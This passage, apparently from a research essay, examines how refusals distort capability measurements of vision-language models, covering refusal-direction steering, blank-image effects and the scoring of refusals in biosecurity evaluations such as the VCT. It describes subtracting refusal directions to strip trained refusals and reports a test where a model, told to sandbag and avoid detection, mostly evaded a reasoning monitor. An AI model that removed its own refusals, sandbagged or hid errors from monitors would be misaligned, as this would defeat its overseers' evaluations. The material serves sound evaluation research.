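Gupta and Chakraborty counted a reply as an abstention if it contained any of 11 phrases, such as "sorry", "unclear" or "not visible". This test would miss one of the paper's own examples of an abstention, Phi's reply "I cannot provide details about that", which contains none of the phrases. If steering made a model decline in words not on the list, the study would have recorded fewer abstentions and more wrong answers, so some of the apparent guesses might be refusals.

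The scoring method can make a large difference to the measured refusal rate. Yin and colleagues scored replies with both a keyword list and a judge model. For requests with images and no steering, the refusal rate was 11 to 32% by the keyword list, depending on the model and layer, and 81 to 95% by the judge, which also counted soft refusals and changes of subject. Under both methods, steering with the real direction raised refusals, while steering with random ones did not.

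### Different refusals may need different directions

A refusal such as "I can't help with that" and a statement of inability such as "the picture is too dark to tell" might depend on different activations. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) tested this in three text models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They computed 11 refusal directions from different kinds of request, including requests that were harmful, lacked necessary information, needed abilities the model didn't have, or treated the model as a human being.

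The researchers compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Most pairs scored between 0.4 and 0.6. The directions for safety refusals were more similar to each other than to those for missing information or missing abilities.

When the researchers removed a safety direction, most of the safety refusals disappeared, but the models still refused roughly 30 to 50% of the requests in the other groups. A direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds worked much more broadly, reversing 70 to 87% of the refusals in a combined set, depending on the model.

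If a tester removes a safety direction from a VLM and the model still replies that it cannot tell who is in a photograph, that reply isn't evidence of inability, because the remaining refusal may come from a component that the direction didn't cover. Before drawing a conclusion, the tester should compute a direction from refusals of the same kind or from a broad mixture. The same caution applies to Phi, because it still abstained on 33% of the VQA-v2 questions after steering, and its activations for answers and abstentions had overlapped heavily along the refusal direction.

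Adding nearly any of the directions made the models refuse most requests, including harmless ones, but the wording of the refusal depended on the direction. One made the models emphasise that they were not human, another made them reply that they didn't understand, and others made them mention harm or the law. Joad and colleagues conclude that the directions share a common core that affects whether a model refuses, and differ mainly in how it refuses. When a tester causes a refusal by steering, the steering can therefore also determine the reason given in the refusal.

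*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) points out that successful steering does not show that one direction controls refusal, since a model may have several routes to the same reply. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) reports that when models write out their reasoning before they answer, that reasoning disrupts simple steering of refusals. A method that works on an older VLM may therefore fail on a newer one for reasons unrelated to what it can see.

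### How a blank image changes refusals

Zhang and colleagues' experiments with a plain white picture show how refusals can change when the image contains nothing to recognise. None of their text requests mentioned an image. The requests included 1,319 that were harmless but sounded risky, such as one for help with a fake online persona for a prank, and 655 that were harmful.

The researchers wanted to separate a model's readiness to refuse from its ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. They measured readiness with a threshold from signal detection theory:

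$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[z(H) + z(F)\big]$$

H is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, F is the share of harmless ones it refuses, and z converts each share into a position on a standard bell curve, with 50% at zero. A lower c means the model refuses more readily. With the white picture, Qwen3-VL-2B refused 74.1% of the harmless requests, up from 40.0%, and 96.8% of the harmful ones, up from 90.1%, so its threshold c fell from −0.52 to about −1.25.

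The white picture made models refuse more readily in 10 of the 22 settings and less readily in 7. One version of LLaVA-1.5, called Clean, went from refusing 61.8% of harmful requests to 29.3%. An ordinary photograph usually had about the same effect, so the presence of an image mattered more than its content.

Zhang and colleagues then looked for the cause in the activations of five models. They computed a refusal direction from text requests and measured how far the activations lay along it just before the reply began. They call this measurement the refusal signal. They used the text-only requests to work out how the signal relates to the chance of refusal, then predicted how much the picture's effect on the signal should change the refusal rate. The table compares the predicted and actual changes for harmless requests, in percentage points.

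| Model | Actual change in refusals | Change predicted from the signal |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | +27.6 | +15.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5 Clean | −16.6 | −13.3 |
| MiMo-VL-7B | −23.7 | −50.8 |
| Kimi-VL | +19.0 | −2.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5 Mixed | +15.2 | −0.2 |

In the first three models, the signal rose or fell along with refusals. In Kimi-VL and another version of LLaVA-1.5, called Mixed, refusals rose by 15 to 19 points while the signal hardly changed. Something the text-based direction doesn't capture caused those extra refusals. Subtracting that direction might therefore not remove them, and a tester could mistake them for inability.

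The researchers also changed Qwen3-VL-8B's activations directly. They computed the average change that the white picture caused at the last token before the reply. Adding this change to 100 harmless requests without a picture raised refusals from 44 to 65, and subtracting it from requests with the picture lowered refusals from 81 to 64. Random vectors of the same size changed the count by only 5 and 2, neither clearly different from zero. This is stronger causal evidence than Gupta and Chakraborty's, but it covers one model, and the activation change accounts for only about half of the picture's effect.

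In another experiment, on Qwen3-VL-8B, the picture came after the request. The model processes its input from left to right, so the picture could not change how it had processed the request. When the researchers stopped the later tokens from drawing on the picture, refusals in a separate run fell from 82 to 55 out of 100, close to the 46 without a picture. The picture was therefore acting on the last steps before the reply. The requests were about text, so these experiments do not show whether the same process stops a model from describing photographs.

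### Steering towards refusal

Steering can also make VLMs refuse questions they would normally answer. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Steering to Say No* with ScienceQA and MMMU, two benchmarks of academic questions. They wanted the model to keep answering questions on a few subjects, such as biology and geography, and trained a small add-on to make it refuse the rest.

To compute the direction, the researchers ran each off-limits question twice, once as it was and once with a refusal such as "Sorry," already written after it, and took the difference between the average activations. Because both averages came from the same questions, differences in subject mostly cancelled out. Comparing refused questions with answered ones would be less reliable because the two groups may differ in subject or difficulty. The direction may still partly reflect the word "Sorry" rather than the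 process that leads a model to write it.

Steering alone made the model refuse nearly everything. The refusal rate rose from 0 to 95% for off-limits questions and from 0 to 97% for permitted ones. Yang and colleagues then trained the add-on to leave the activations unchanged when a question was permitted. This cut the refusal rate for permitted questions to 0.5% and kept the rate for off-limits questions at 95%.

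The model still had its knowledge of the off-limits subjects, so these refusals can't be used to judge what it could answer. Such a model is useful for checking other tests. Researchers could record how many photographs a VLM describes correctly, then steer it to refuse them and see whether rewording, prefilling or probing recovers the same descriptions. Unlike a password-locked model's weights, its weights would stay the same. Removing the steering would restore its answers exactly, so the researchers would know the right result in advance.

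Directions computed from text can also make VLMs refuse requests that come with images, but less predictably. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) found that their effect varied between models and layers, and that they made models refuse safe requests because images shift activations away from those that text produces. Correcting for that shift reduced the problem. A tester who subtracts a text-based direction will probably have similar trouble, so it is worth comparing the results with those from a direction computed from questions about images.

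The strength of the steering also matters. Suresh and colleagues chose it using a separate set of 250 questions. Their steered models refused more of the unanswerable questions but none of the 704 requests to describe a picture. The researchers also point out that steering shows only that a direction can influence replies. An unaltered model may reach the same refusal in another way.

### Applying this to a trained refusal

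None of these studies removed a VLM's trained refusal to describe an image and then checked whether the new answers were right. A tester with access to the weights could run this test with the controls that Gupta and Chakraborty left out.

Suppose a VLM refuses to name the landmarks in 200 photographs. After the tester subtracts a refusal direction computed from other photographs, the model offers names for 180 of the landmarks, and 120 are correct. Subtracting random vectors of the same size produces only 4 answers, so the effect depends on the direction subtracted. When the tester keeps the steering but removes the photographs, the model gets only 10 right, so guessing explains little of the result. The model could apparently have named more than half of the landmarks it refused to name.

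The tester also steers the model on landmarks that it names willingly, which lowers its accuracy on them from 80% to 70%. Because steering causes some errors, the 120 correct names probably understate how many of the refused photographs the model can identify. If the model had given 180 names and got only 12 right, while still scoring 70% on the landmarks it names willingly, steering could not have caused most of the mistakes, and the model would have been refusing photographs that it mostly could not identify.

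## Do refusals make dangerous-capability evaluations of images read too low?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could give someone serious help in causing large-scale harm. Refusals can make the score too low because a model usually scores zero on a question it refuses, even if it knows the answer. According to OpenAI's September 2026 figures, refusals may have lowered GPT-6 Astra's score by up to 7 percentage points on a virology test that includes images, and by up to 27 points on a test of practical laboratory knowledge. Whether the model passed OpenAI's threshold depended on how refusals were treated in the laboratory test, but not in the virology test.

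### From a score to a decision

Developers run these evaluations before release to decide which protections a model needs. Anthropic's policy sets two levels for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower level, CB-1, if it could significantly help people with basic technical training produce and use known kinds of weapons with catastrophic potential. It reaches the higher level, CB-2, if it could replace the scarce experts a well-funded team would need to develop a new kind of weapon with such potential.

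In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic sets a threshold for "notable" performance on each automated test. On the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which asks about problems in laboratory work, the threshold is the average score of human experts, 22.1%. Mythos 5.1 scored 58%. It also scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, above the threshold of 0.80. Anthropic concluded that the model may have reached CB-1 and applied the corresponding protections, which include real-time filters on conversations and security against theft of the weights.

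Scores had less influence on the decision about CB-2. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had not reached that level because it had few new ideas, showed poor strategic judgement and made mistakes that only an expert would catch. Much of this assessment came from experts who worked with the model.

A score that is too low could lead a developer to release a model with too little protection. On the first of the long tasks, Mythos 5.1 passed by one point, so a few refusals could have made it fail. The danger is smaller when the protections are already in place, and Anthropic writes that it may then spend less time determining whether a model has crossed the threshold.

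### Four ways to score refused questions

Suppose a test has 100 questions about images. A model answers 60, gets 45 of them right, and refuses the other 40. The tester wants to know its true score, meaning the score it would get if it tried to answer everything. If N is the number of questions, C the number of correct answers and R the number of refusals, then

$$\frac{C}{N} \;\le\; \text{true score} \;\le\; \frac{C+R}{N}$$

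The true score is therefore between 45% and 85%. The tester can report either end of this range or a figure inside it, and each choice depends on a different assumption.

| Treatment of the 40 refusals | Score | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as wrong | 45% | The model could not have answered any of them |
| Leave them out | 75% | The model would have done as well on them as on the 60 it answered |
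| Count them as right | 85% | The model could have answered all of them |
| Estimate from a helpful-only version | 61% | The helpful-only version can answer the same questions as the released model |

For the last estimate, the tester gives a random 20 of the refused questions to the helpful-only version, which gets 8 right, or 40%. The tester therefore expects the model to be able to answer 16 of the 40 refused questions, which gives 45 + 16 = 61.

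Leaving out the refusals can bias the result, because the model's refusals then determine which questions remain in the test. The most hazardous questions may also be the most specialised, in which case the 75% is too high. But a model could also refuse easy questions because they contain alarming words, and the 75% could then be too low.

The 61% is the best of the four estimates, but it is rough. The tester gave the helpful-only version only 20 of the 40 questions, and it got 8 right. Even if it is a perfect substitute for the released model, the true score could be anywhere from 53% to 73%. Giving it all 40 questions would remove this uncertainty. The tester should also give it the 60 questions that the released model answered. If it gets about 45 of them right, it is probably a fair substitute. If it gets only 36 right, it is weaker than the released model and the 61% is probably too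 low.

The choice of method matters only if it changes which side of the threshold the model falls on. At a threshold of 40% or 90%, every method puts the model on the same side. At 60%, the model reaches the threshold if it could have answered at least 15 of the 40 refused questions. The estimate is 16, which is so close to 15 that a sample of 20 is too small to rely on.

Refusals by a filter are easier to handle. If a filter blocked 30 of the 40 questions, the developer can switch it off and ask the same model those 30 again. This is better than using a helpful-only version because the weights stay the same. The model itself may still refuse some of the 30, and the developer will need another method for those.

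The upper limit of 85% is too low if some of the replies marked as wrong were vague refusals that the tester missed, or deliberately wrong answers (sandbagging). The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which OpenAI told Astra to underperform on multiple-choice questions about dangerous subjects. Its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%, and counting refusals as correct would not have recovered those 16 points. When OpenAI also told Astra to avoid detection, a monitor that read its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of its deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of them for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was following instructions, so the experiment doesn't show that it sandbags by itself.

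### The Virology Capabilities Test

The VCT is the main dangerous-capability test with images in recent system cards from Anthropic and OpenAI. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on preventing pandemics, built the test and described it in *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*. Virologists wrote more than 500 questions based on their own laboratory work. Other experts reviewed the questions without knowing who wrote them, and the team removed those that non-experts could answer by searching the web. Of the 322 questions that remained, 221 contain an image and the rest are text only. A typical question describes an experiment and asks what went wrong or what to do next.

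In the version that OpenAI uses, four to ten statements follow each question, and a model gets credit only if it selects all the true ones and none of the false ones. A model that selects at least one statement has 15 possible answers when there are four statements and 1,023 when there are ten, so blind guessing scores very low.

Human experts averaged 22.1% on questions SecureBio gave them from their own areas of expertise. OpenAI's o3, the best model in the original 2025 results, scored 43.8% on the whole test and outscored 94% of the virologists on the questions they were given. The experts' low average needs careful interpretation because the correct answers are the ones a few virologists agreed on. SecureBio concludes that individual experts are worse than expected at finding that consensus, and that leading models are surprisingly good at it.

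Newer models score higher. Besides the 58% for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports 59% for Claude Mythos 5 and 55% for Claude Opus 5. These figures come from an updated version of the test. On the older version, the order was reversed, with Mythos 5 at 56% and Opus 5 at 59%. Anthropic does not consider the differences meaningful, and a gap of a few points could just as easily come from how testers score refusals.

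In its announcement of the 2025 results, SecureBio gave one score for each model but did not explain how refusals affected it or report separate results for the questions with images. When it tested a pre-release version of Astra in 2026, it excluded refused questions and reported 57.8%, the highest score it had seen. If SecureBio counted refusals as wrong in 2025, part of the rise from o3's 43.8% that year would come from the change in scoring.

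### What refusals changed for GPT-6 Astra

Four tests were used to decide whether Astra had reached OpenAI's "High" level in biology, meaning a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. OpenAI reported two scores for each test, one counting refusals as failures and the other counting them as successes. The difference between the scores shows how many questions Astra refused. The column that leaves refusals out is not in the system card but is calculated from the other two scores, assuming that refused questions had earned no points.

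| Test | Refusals wrong | Refusals left out | Refusals right | OpenAI's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting (VCT) | 55.8% | 60.2% | 63.1% | 31% |
| Errors in published protocols | 41.4% | 43.1% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Practical laboratory knowledge | 63.3% | 86.4% | 90.0% | 80% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 48.4% | 57.0% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

On the VCT, Astra refused about 24 of the 322 questions. These refusals matter little for the decision, because even the lowest score is far above the threshold, which is OpenAI's estimate of what an expert at the 80th percentile would score.

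The test of practical laboratory knowledge has only 60 questions. Astra got 38 right and 6 wrong, and did not fully answer the other 16. To reach 80%, it would have needed 10 of those 16. It would have got about 4 by guessing among the four options, for a total of 70%, or about 14 if it had been as accurate as on the questions it answered. The refusals therefore leave open whether Astra could reach 80%, and settling that would require a helpful-only version or another form of elicitation.

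OpenAI counted this test as passed. Astra scored above the threshold on three of the four tests, and OpenAI decided to treat it as High as a precaution. If refusals had been counted as wrong, Astra would have scored above the threshold on only two. OpenAI also warned that some of these tests may no longer distinguish between strong models.

Counting refusals as correct is cautious when making such a decision, but it makes scores a misleading measure of progress, since a model that refused every question would score 100%. Astra refused more often than earlier models on some of these tests, and OpenAI attributes the large jumps in some scores mostly to safety training rather than greater ability.

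### Helpful-only versions in practice

For its "Critical" level, which concerns help for experts developing new threats, OpenAI reports results from a helpful-only version of Astra, because it trains its released models to refuse much of this work. The helpful-only version scored lower than the ordinary version on a test of predicting how mutations affect a human protein (0.35 against 0.40), but slightly higher on two other prediction tests. These differences may be noise, or the two versions may differ in more than their refusals. Comparing the better of the two results with its threshold, as OpenAI did, guards against either version doing unusually badly.

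Anthropic found that several of its tests of Mythos 5.1 were prone to "refusal-based underperformance", including the expert trials and the automated tests for CB-1, such as the VCT. Several of the reported scores therefore come from an earlier helpful-only version. Even that version refused or underperformed on a small share of the biology tasks, though Anthropic believes this did not significantly affect its conclusions. Anthropic also suspects that some weaknesses, such as overoptimistic plans, may be worse in the helpful-only version than in the released model.

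The system card doesn't identify which version produced each score. It also states that all the evaluations ran on the final version, which conflicts with the description of the earlier one. A reader therefore can't tell whether the 58% on the VCT includes refusals by the released model or comes from a version that rarely refused.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 also describes a mixture of test setups. Anthropic treats this model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It tested the model's behaviour as an agent without the extra safeguards customers encounter, and measured how well a helpful-only variant could plan and run a simulated covert influence campaign. The variant was better at this than Opus 5 and slightly worse than Mythos 5.1.

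Some image tests in system cards measure how safely a model responds, not its ability. OpenAI gave Astra forbidden requests that combined text and images, and recorded the share of replies that were safe. A model that couldn't understand the images might do well on this test, because a confused reply is often harmless. The results therefore shouldn't be combined with the VCT score as if both measured what Astra can make out in an image.

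### How often do models refuse biology questions?

Three benchmarks from 2026 measured refusals in biology directly, but they used written requests or AI-agent tasks that mostly involved data files, so their refusal rates may not apply to questions about images. Zhang and colleagues found that even a blank picture can make a model refuse more or less often.

| Benchmark | Requests | Systems tested | Lowest and highest refusal rate |
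|---|---|---|---|
| RefusalBench | 141 questions about protein design | 19 models | 0.1% and 94.6% |
| BioSecBench-Refusal | 61 routine research tasks for agents | 16 combinations of model and agent software | 7% and 74% |
| BioTIER | 398 high-risk requests | 52 models | 5.6% and 96.4% |

Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, wrote 47 protein-design tasks, each in three versions that differed only in the target: a harmless protein, a borderline one, or one from an organism or toxin that calls for special caution. They asked each question five times. Refusal rates differed greatly between providers, with Anthropic's models far more likely to refuse than the others.

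The researchers attribute this to the way people access the models and not to the weights, partly because judges assigned safety policy as the reason for 99.8% of the Anthropic refusals. This is weak evidence, since a model trained to refuse could cite a policy just as consistently as a filter. When the researchers changed the system prompt, refusal rates varied by at most 6.7 points for the Anthropic models they tested and by 27 to 87 points for the others. That result fits a filter better, but firm training could also produce it.

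#### Counting refusals by filters

Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) had better evidence in *BioSecBench-Refusal* about where refusals came from, because they looked for the codes and fixed messages that each company's service returns when its filter blocks a request. Most refusals came from these filters. With GPT-5.5, for example, the filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks, while the model itself refused only 4%.

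The 4% is hard to interpret because the model received only the tasks that the filter let through. It refused about 7% of those. If it refused the blocked tasks at the same rate, switching off the filter would remove most of the refusals. But the blocked tasks probably contained more alarming language, so the model may have refused them more often.

The benchmark also has 46 invented tasks with a hazard hidden in the attached data. Systems refused between 1% and 62% of these, and most refused them less often than the routine tasks. The filters seem to react mainly to words in the request. This matters for capability tests because the questions left after filtering are the ones with the least alarming wording rather than a random sample.

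The researchers also asked agents to judge whether a task was safe instead of doing it. GPT-5.5 itself then refused 20% of the routine tasks, up from 4%, while the filter again blocked 40%. The researchers left out refused and failed runs when they scored the agents' judgements. Because the scores cover only the remaining runs, the researchers call their conclusions preliminary.

#### A moving target

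*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 398 requests they should refuse for general users and 144 harmless ones they should answer. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which gives another model's results on the same 542 prompts, describes them all as text only.

Marshall and colleagues retested four leading models in July 2026, weeks after the first run, using the same prompts and scoring. Claude Opus 4.8 hardly changed, but the share of high-risk requests refused fell from 67.2% to 52.3% for GPT-5.5 and from 80.2% to 68% for Grok 4.20, and rose from 45.5% to 73.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. None of Gemini's refusals came from the API in the first run, but almost all did in the second. Google appears to have added a filter between the runs, so someone comparing Gemini's capability-test scores from before and after could have mistaken the filter's effect for a loss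 of ability.

BioTIER's scoring rules make it unsuitable for measuring ability. A model that gives generic information instead of the specific details requested counts as refusing, whether it withheld the details or was unable to provide them. An answer that gives the details counts as compliance even if the details are wrong. Marshall and colleagues say that the benchmark measures whether a model answers rather than its knowledge.

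Their results also show how leaving out refusals can unbalance a test. A single topic accounted for 42 to 45% of the high-risk requests that the four most cautious models answered. If a capability test had the same mix of requests and the tester scored only the answered ones, this topic would influence the result far more than its share of the test.

A count of refusals can also miss replies that hedge but still give some help. Weidener and colleagues found that nine of 18 leading models often replied this way about the riskiest targets. A scorer on a capability test would probably mark such a reply wrong. If refusals were then counted as correct to get an upper limit on the model's score, this reply would still be marked wrong, and the limit would be too low.

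### Scores that are too high

A score can also be too high as a measure of image understanding, because some questions are answerable without the image. Suppose the helpful-only version in the earlier example gets 61% of all 100 questions right, but still gets 50% right when the tester removes the images. The formula for correcting guesses gives

$$\frac{0.61 - 0.50}{1 - 0.50} = 0.22$$

By this estimate, the model read the answer from the image on 22% of the questions. A tester who corrected for refusals but not for guesses would report a figure almost three times as high.

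The VCT's overall score can't rule out this problem. A model that answered all 101 text-only questions correctly and failed every question with an image would score 31.4%, which is above the experts' average and OpenAI's threshold of 31%. Astra got about 180 questions right even with refusals counted as wrong, so at least 79 of those questions had images. But it might have answered some of them from the text alone, and removing questions that people can answer by searching the web does not prevent this. Running the test again without the images would show how much they contribute.

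How serious the inflation is depends on what the model used instead of the image. If it found the fault from the description of the experiment alone, it could give the same advice to a user who described the experiment in words, so the score overstates its ability to understand images but not its ability to help. If it picked the right statements because of how they were worded, the score overstates both abilities.

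In the 2023 GPT-4V system card, OpenAI wrote that GPT-4V inherited GPT-4's assessment for weapons and similar risks because image input "does not meaningfully alter the capabilities" in those areas. OpenAI therefore did not focus on these risks when it tested the model with images.

This view was reasonable at the time, given the mistakes that outside experts found. GPT-4V could read complex scientific figures, but it sometimes merged neighbouring labels into terms that don't exist, and it missed characters and mathematical symbols. It misidentified drugs such as cocaine from drawings of their chemical structure. It recognised some poisonous mushrooms, but OpenAI considered it too unreliable for identifying dangerous substances. The mistakes were wrong answers rather than refusals, so they are evidence of inability, unlike GPT-4V's 0% for identifying people.

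Unlike in 2023, Anthropic and OpenAI now both include a test with images among the tests they use to decide on biology safeguards. Current models do far better than experts on that test. But the published scores combine questions with and without images, so they don't establish that images add much to the danger.

Even an accurate score measures how well a model answers questions, not what someone could do with the answers. SecureBio notes that the VCT covers standard methods researchers use every day and does not measure how hazardous a model is. Marshall and colleagues describe a randomised trial in which AI models from mid-2025 gave novices no statistically significant overall advantage in laboratory work, although they showed signs of helping with some steps. Correcting a score for refusals therefore gives a better estimate of what a model can answer, which is only one part of the risk.

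### Test the weights or the deployed system?

Refusals make a score too low if it is meant to measure what the model's weights can do, so the tester should remove them in that case. They are part of the result if the score is meant to measure what a user can get from the released product.

The main argument for testing the weights is that developers use the result to decide which safeguards a model needs. If the existing safeguards lower the score, the developer might conclude that the model is harmless and relax them, which would make the hidden ability available. Safeguards can also fail. Anthropic's protections for Mythos 5.1 include rewards for reporting ways around them, as well as security against theft of the weights. Someone who stole the weights could run the model without any filter and train away its refusals.

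Developers can also release the same model with different safeguards for different users. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model. Fable 5.2 is available to everyone and has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, while organisations can apply for access to Mythos 5.2 for beneficial work in those fields. A low score for Fable 5.2 on a biology test might only reflect its safeguards, in which case it would be weak evidence of what approved users can do with Mythos 5.2.

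One argument for testing the deployed system is that nearly everyone uses a model through its safeguards. A helpful-only version that never leaves the developer's computers may score very highly but give outsiders no help. Testing the weights also can't show whether the filters work. Wintermute and colleagues found that filters blocked legitimate research but let concealed hazards through. They could discover this only because they tested complete systems.

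A deployed system may also be more capable than a test of the model alone suggests, because it may search the web, run programs or use other tools. Testing the system with those tools and all its safeguards in place gives a more realistic estimate of the help a malicious user could get today.

Open-weight models complicate both positions. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* estimates that they are only about four months behind closed models in capability. The most cautious open-weight model SecureBio tested refused less than half of the high-risk requests. SecureBio argues that even the best safeguards on closed models provide little practical security if everyone has access to equally capable models that answer freely. Anyone can remove an open-weight model's refusals, so the weights are in effect the deployed system.

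Developers need to test both the model's weights and the complete system, starting with the weights. They can use the first test to learn what the model can do and decide which safeguards it needs, and the second to check whether those safeguards work. A score from the complete system can't replace the first test, because it doesn't distinguish refusal from inability.

Developers could make scores on tests with images much easier to interpret by reporting how many questions the model got right, got wrong and refused, and how many a filter blocked, with separate counts for questions with and without images. Readers can work out from OpenAI's two scores for Astra that it refused about 24 VCT questions, but not whether those questions contained images.
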